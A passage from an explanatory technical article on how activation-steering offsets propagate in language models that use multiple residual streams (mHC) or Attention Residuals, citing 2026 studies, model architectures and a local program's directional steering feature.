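The maps of a trained model determine which of these cases matters in practice. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 512 passages of web text through DeepSeek-V4-Flash and recorded the maps at all 86 sublayers. The model has 284 billion parameters, 43 layers and four streams of width 4,096.

The effective number of streams a map uses is 1 divided by the sum of its squared weights, after the weights are scaled to sum to one. Four equal weights give 4, and a single non-zero weight gives 1. The averages were 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing, so a typical sublayer uses about two of the four streams.

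The dominant stream is fairly stable across tokens but changes with depth. In a given read map, an average of 87 per cent of tokens in a passage had the same dominant stream. Streams 0 and 1 dominated reading at 32 of the 44 sublayers in layers 0 to 21, while streams 2 and 3 dominated at 36 of the 42 in layers 22 to 42 (layers and streams are numbered from zero). The dominant stream for writing differed from the one for reading at 38 per cent of sublayers.

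The mixers were also closer to the identity matrix in the second half of the layers. Zhao and colleagues found that the average absolute difference between a mixer's entries and those of the identity matrix was 0.046 in layers 0 to 21 and 0.009 in layers 22 to 42. In a four-stream mixer, the average share that a stream takes from the others is twice this difference, or about 9 per cent per sublayer in the earlier layers and 2 per cent in the later ones.

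They then changed the maps without retraining the model. Perplexity is measured on web text, and the score is the average over six benchmarks. A dash means the paper gives no score.

| Change | Perplexity | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | 84.2 |
| Keep the three largest read weights | 11.42 | 83.8 |
| Keep the three largest write weights | 11.46 | 84.2 |
| Keep the two largest read weights | 12.51 | 81.3 |
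| Keep the two largest write weights | 12.72 | 77.6 |
| No mixing in layers 22 to 42 | 11.37 | 84.3 |
| No mixing in layers 0 to 21 | 15.78 | – |
| Fixed average mixers in layers 0 to 21 | 11.18 | 84.0 |

Removing the early mixers raised perplexity by 41 per cent, while removing the late ones raised it by only 1.9 per cent. This model had learned to rely on early mixing, and a model trained without mixing might have compensated, so the large increase does not show that models need early mixing.

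Keeping only the two largest write weights reduced the model's GSM8K score from 95.8 to 58.2, though most other scores hardly changed. The effective count of two therefore does not mean that two streams would be enough.

For steering, treating the mixers as fixed matrices is probably a reasonable approximation on ordinary text, because replacing each early mixer with its average over many tokens barely affected the model (last row). The approximation may not hold for a strong offset, which can push the streams outside their usual range. The experiment also left the read and write maps free to vary.

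### What this means for editing one stream

An offset added to stream 0 in an early layer can spread to the other streams over many sublayers before layer 22, but one added in layer 23 mostly stays in stream 0. If 2 per cent leaves per sublayer, roughly half would still be there at the end of the model, and most late sublayers read mainly from streams 2 and 3. A scan that tests only stream 0 could therefore make late layers wrongly appear unresponsive to steering.

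Adding δ to all four streams avoids having to choose one, but it also changes δ's strength relative to the activations in the sublayer's input. The streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash start out identical but soon point in different directions, with an average cosine of 0.40 between them from layer 1 onwards. When a read map combines them, the result is shorter than their average length, whereas the four copies of δ all point in the same direction and so lose no length. For two streams of equal length with equal read weights and a cosine of 0.4, the combined vector is 84 per cent as long as either stream. An offset with a relative strength of 0.10 in each stream then has a relative strength of about 0.12 in the sublayer's input.

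The mean difference between positive and negative examples can differ between streams, so the natural extension of CAA is to use one vector per stream, for a total of four vectors, or 16,384 numbers. Using one stream's mean difference for all four would probably suit some streams better than others. There seems to be no published comparison of these options in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### Removing and restoring streams

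Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment in *Ablate and Rescue* to test what the streams contribute to the output. They trained an open mHC model with 781 million parameters and four streams. One layer at a time, they set two streams to zero, then restored one of the two from a normal run. They kept the maps fixed at their values from that run, as in the first part of the derivation above.

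Damage here is the KL divergence between the normal and the altered predictions. The table shows how much of the damage disappeared when one stream was restored, averaged over layers.

| Stream left at zero | Restored: 0 | Restored: 1 | Restored: 2 | Restored: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 59% | 75% | 66% |
| 1 | 84% | – | 81% | 82% |
| 2 | 81% | 58% | – | 72% |
| 3 | 71% | 67% | 73% | – |

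Streams 0 and 2 can largely replace each other, since restoring either one removed at least three quarters of the damage. The effects were less equal for streams 1 and 3, where restoring stream 3 removed 82 per cent of the damage and restoring stream 1 removed 67 per cent. Peng and colleagues found no pair in which restoring both streams reduced the damage but restoring just one did not. They also note that the model can depend more on one stream than on another with similar contents, so similarity alone is a poor guide to which stream to edit.

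The model is weak by current standards, passing the researchers' knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. Setting a whole stream to zero is also a much larger change than adding a steering vector. Zhao and colleagues mention earlier work on even smaller models with unconstrained hyper-connections, in which one stream dominated throughout. No stream dominates this way in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so researchers have to measure the pattern separately for each model.

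### Attention Residuals

*Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Moonshot's Kimi team, replaces the fixed sum of layer outputs with attention over the outputs of earlier layers, rather than adding parallel streams. The change is motivated by the growth of the residual stream described earlier, which makes each new output a smaller part of the sum.

González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, write the full form in a notation that makes it easy to compare with the ordinary rule. Let o_0 be the embedding and o_i the output of sublayer i, counting attention and feedforward sublayers together. The input to sublayer k, before its usual normalisation, is

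input_k = Σ_i α_ki o_i, over all i below k

The weights α_ki come from a softmax, so they are positive and sum to one. Each output's score is the dot product of RMSNorm(o_i) with a query vector learned for sublayer k. The query is the same for every token, but the weights differ between tokens because the stored outputs differ. An ordinary pre-norm model uses the same sum with every weight equal to one.

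This attention works across depth at a single token position, not between tokens.

The full form has to keep every sublayer's output in memory. The block form groups neighbouring sublayers into blocks and stores only the sum of each block's outputs. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), a sublayer then attends to the embedding, the sums of all completed blocks, and the partial sum of the current block. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka puts the overhead in Kimi K3 at about 4 per cent for training and 2 per cent for inference, and reports a small but consistent improvement.

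### Where an offset goes

The input to a sublayer is now a temporary mixture. Suppose a program adds δ to input_k. Sublayer k produces a different output o_k, and the model stores it. The next sublayer then computes its own mixture from the stored outputs:

input_(k+1) = Σ_i α_(k+1),i o_i, over i from 0 to k

This sum includes the changed o_k but not the offset δ, so δ can affect the rest of the model only through sublayer k's response, as in a network without residual connections. If that sublayer hardly responds to δ, the intervention fails, even if later sublayers would have responded strongly to it.

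An offset added to a stored output persists. If the program replaces o_j with o_j + δ and the weights α_kj stay fixed, every later sublayer k receives an extra α_kj δ. The offset is therefore scaled by a factor between zero and one that can differ from one sublayer to the next.

If a sublayer scores three stored outputs 2, 1 and 0, the softmax weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An offset added to the first output then reaches the sublayer at about 67 per cent of its strength, while the same offset added to the third reaches it at about 9 per cent. A sublayer with a different query could give the third output more weight than the first.

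The offset also changes the weights, because the score of the edited output becomes the dot product of the query with RMSNorm(o_j + δ). If this raises the third score from 0 to 2, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The sublayer then receives 0.42 δ instead of 0.09 δ, along with more of o_3 and less of the other two outputs. The normalisation limits how far the score can rise, but the mixture contains the unnormalised o_j + δ, so a very long offset can still dominate the input.

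Chen and colleagues found that a layer usually gives the most weight to the output just before it, while the embedding keeps some weight throughout. An offset on one stored output is therefore likely to be strongest in the next sublayer and weaker later. In an ordinary model, the offset also gets relatively weaker with depth, but only because the rest of the stream grows.

A program could imitate an ordinary offset by adding δ to the input of every sublayer from the chosen depth onwards, including the mixture that goes to the unembedding if the model forms one there. Adding δ to all stored outputs has the same effect on the next sublayer, since the mixture weights sum to one. But the model then stores new outputs without δ added, so later inputs contain a smaller fraction of δ unless the program edits those outputs too.

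The offset's strength needs recalibrating in either case. A weighted average of outputs is never longer than the longest of them, whereas an ordinary residual stream can become much longer than any single output. An offset that was moderate in an ordinary model could therefore be very large here.

In the block form, the current block behaves partly like an ordinary residual stream. An offset added to any sublayer's output enters the block's running sum with a weight of one and stays there until the block is complete. Later blocks receive the offset multiplied by the weight they give to that block's sum. If the other outputs stayed the same, the offset would have the same effect on later blocks whichever sublayer of the block it was added to. The exact layer may therefore matter less than the choice of block, except for its effect on the block's remaining sublayers.

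### Designs that keep a stream

Not every version of depth attention removes the ordinary stream. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, keep it and add the weighted mixture on top:

input_k = h + Σ_i α_ki o_i

Here h is the ordinary hidden state. An offset δ added to h alone reaches every later sublayer with a weight of one. If δ is instead added to a sublayer output before the model stores that output, it arrives through both terms, with a total weight of 1 + α_ki. The layer output and the feedforward output are therefore different insertion points even with fixed weights.

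Luo and colleagues report that Attention Residuals without a preserved stream did worse than ordinary residual connections in larger models. At 7.6 billion parameters, perplexity was 17.43 with ordinary connections, 18.58 with Attention Residuals and 16.00 with their own method. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found consistent improvements across model sizes. Luo and colleagues had to write their own version of Attention Residuals, which attends to cumulative hidden states that closely resemble one another, whereas the model in the formula above attends to separate outputs. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence about the version in Kimi K3.

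Linear Depth Memory, proposed by González-Martínez and colleagues, also keeps the ordinary stream and adds the result of a lookup in a fixed-size memory. It had the lowest perplexity of the four designs they compared, which included mHC and Attention Residuals, but their largest models had only 1.5 billion parameters.

### Which models use what

The table lists some large models from 2026.

| Model | Developer | Connection between sublayers |
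|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | Four streams with a doubly stochastic mixer |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | The same, with smaller write weights |
| Hy4-preview | Tencent | Four streams with no mixing |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | Four branches with gates that depend on the input |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Attention Residuals |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base | Yandex | Attention Residuals |

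Moonshot describes Kimi K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). The Yandex model is much smaller, with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0, which makes it a more practical choice for experiments.

The choice of variant affects steering. With no mixing, as in Hy4-preview, an offset added to one stream stays there at full length, and only the sublayers can carry its effect to the other streams. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that write weights above 1 repeatedly amplified sublayer outputs and led to extreme activations, so the developers gradually lowered the upper limit on these weights from 2 to 1 during training. With the limit at 1, an offset added to a sublayer output enters each stream at no more than its original length, whereas in DeepSeek's version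 its length can almost double.

The Kimi team tested Attention Residuals on the Kimi Linear architecture, but Raschka notes in *Attention Residuals* that the released Kimi Linear model uses ordinary residual addition. Despite its title, Zhao's *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* reports experiments on ordinary Qwen models, with a vector spread over their layers.

### Steering in practice

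DwarfStar 4, the program for running DeepSeek-V4-Flash locally, shows that steering such a model is technically possible. DS4's *Directional Steering*, the program's guide to this feature, describes a file with one direction f of length one for each of the 43 layers. The program changes a sublayer output y to

y − s (f · y) f

where s is the strength. With s = 1, this removes the part of y along f, and with s = −1 it doubles that part. A user can apply the edit to attention outputs, feedforward outputs or both, and the default is the feedforward outputs.

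This edit doesn't require choosing a stream, because it happens before the write map distributes the output. Unlike adding a constant vector, it does nothing when the sublayer's output has no component along f, so it can strengthen or weaken something the sublayer already adds but cannot introduce a new direction.

If a user removed the same direction at both sublayers in every layer, only the component already in the embedding would remain, because the maps only scale and add vectors and so could not create a new component along that direction. With the default setting, attention can still add the direction. Using a separate direction for each layer also weakens the guarantee, because one layer can add what another removes.

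Shortly after the feature's release, Goedecke called it "very rudimentary" and said it included little beyond a demonstration that changes how verbose the answers are. Goedecke gave no measurements.

There is little evidence on steering these models. Zhao and colleagues changed the maps and Peng and colleagues removed whole streams, but neither study added a steering vector and measured behaviour. For Attention Residuals, the account of where an offset goes is derived from the equations, and there seem to be no published tests of it in Kimi K3 or the Yandex model. A useful first experiment would add the same vector to one stream, to all streams and to a sublayer output in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, match the relative strength at the next sublayer's input, and compare the change in behaviour and the loss of ability.
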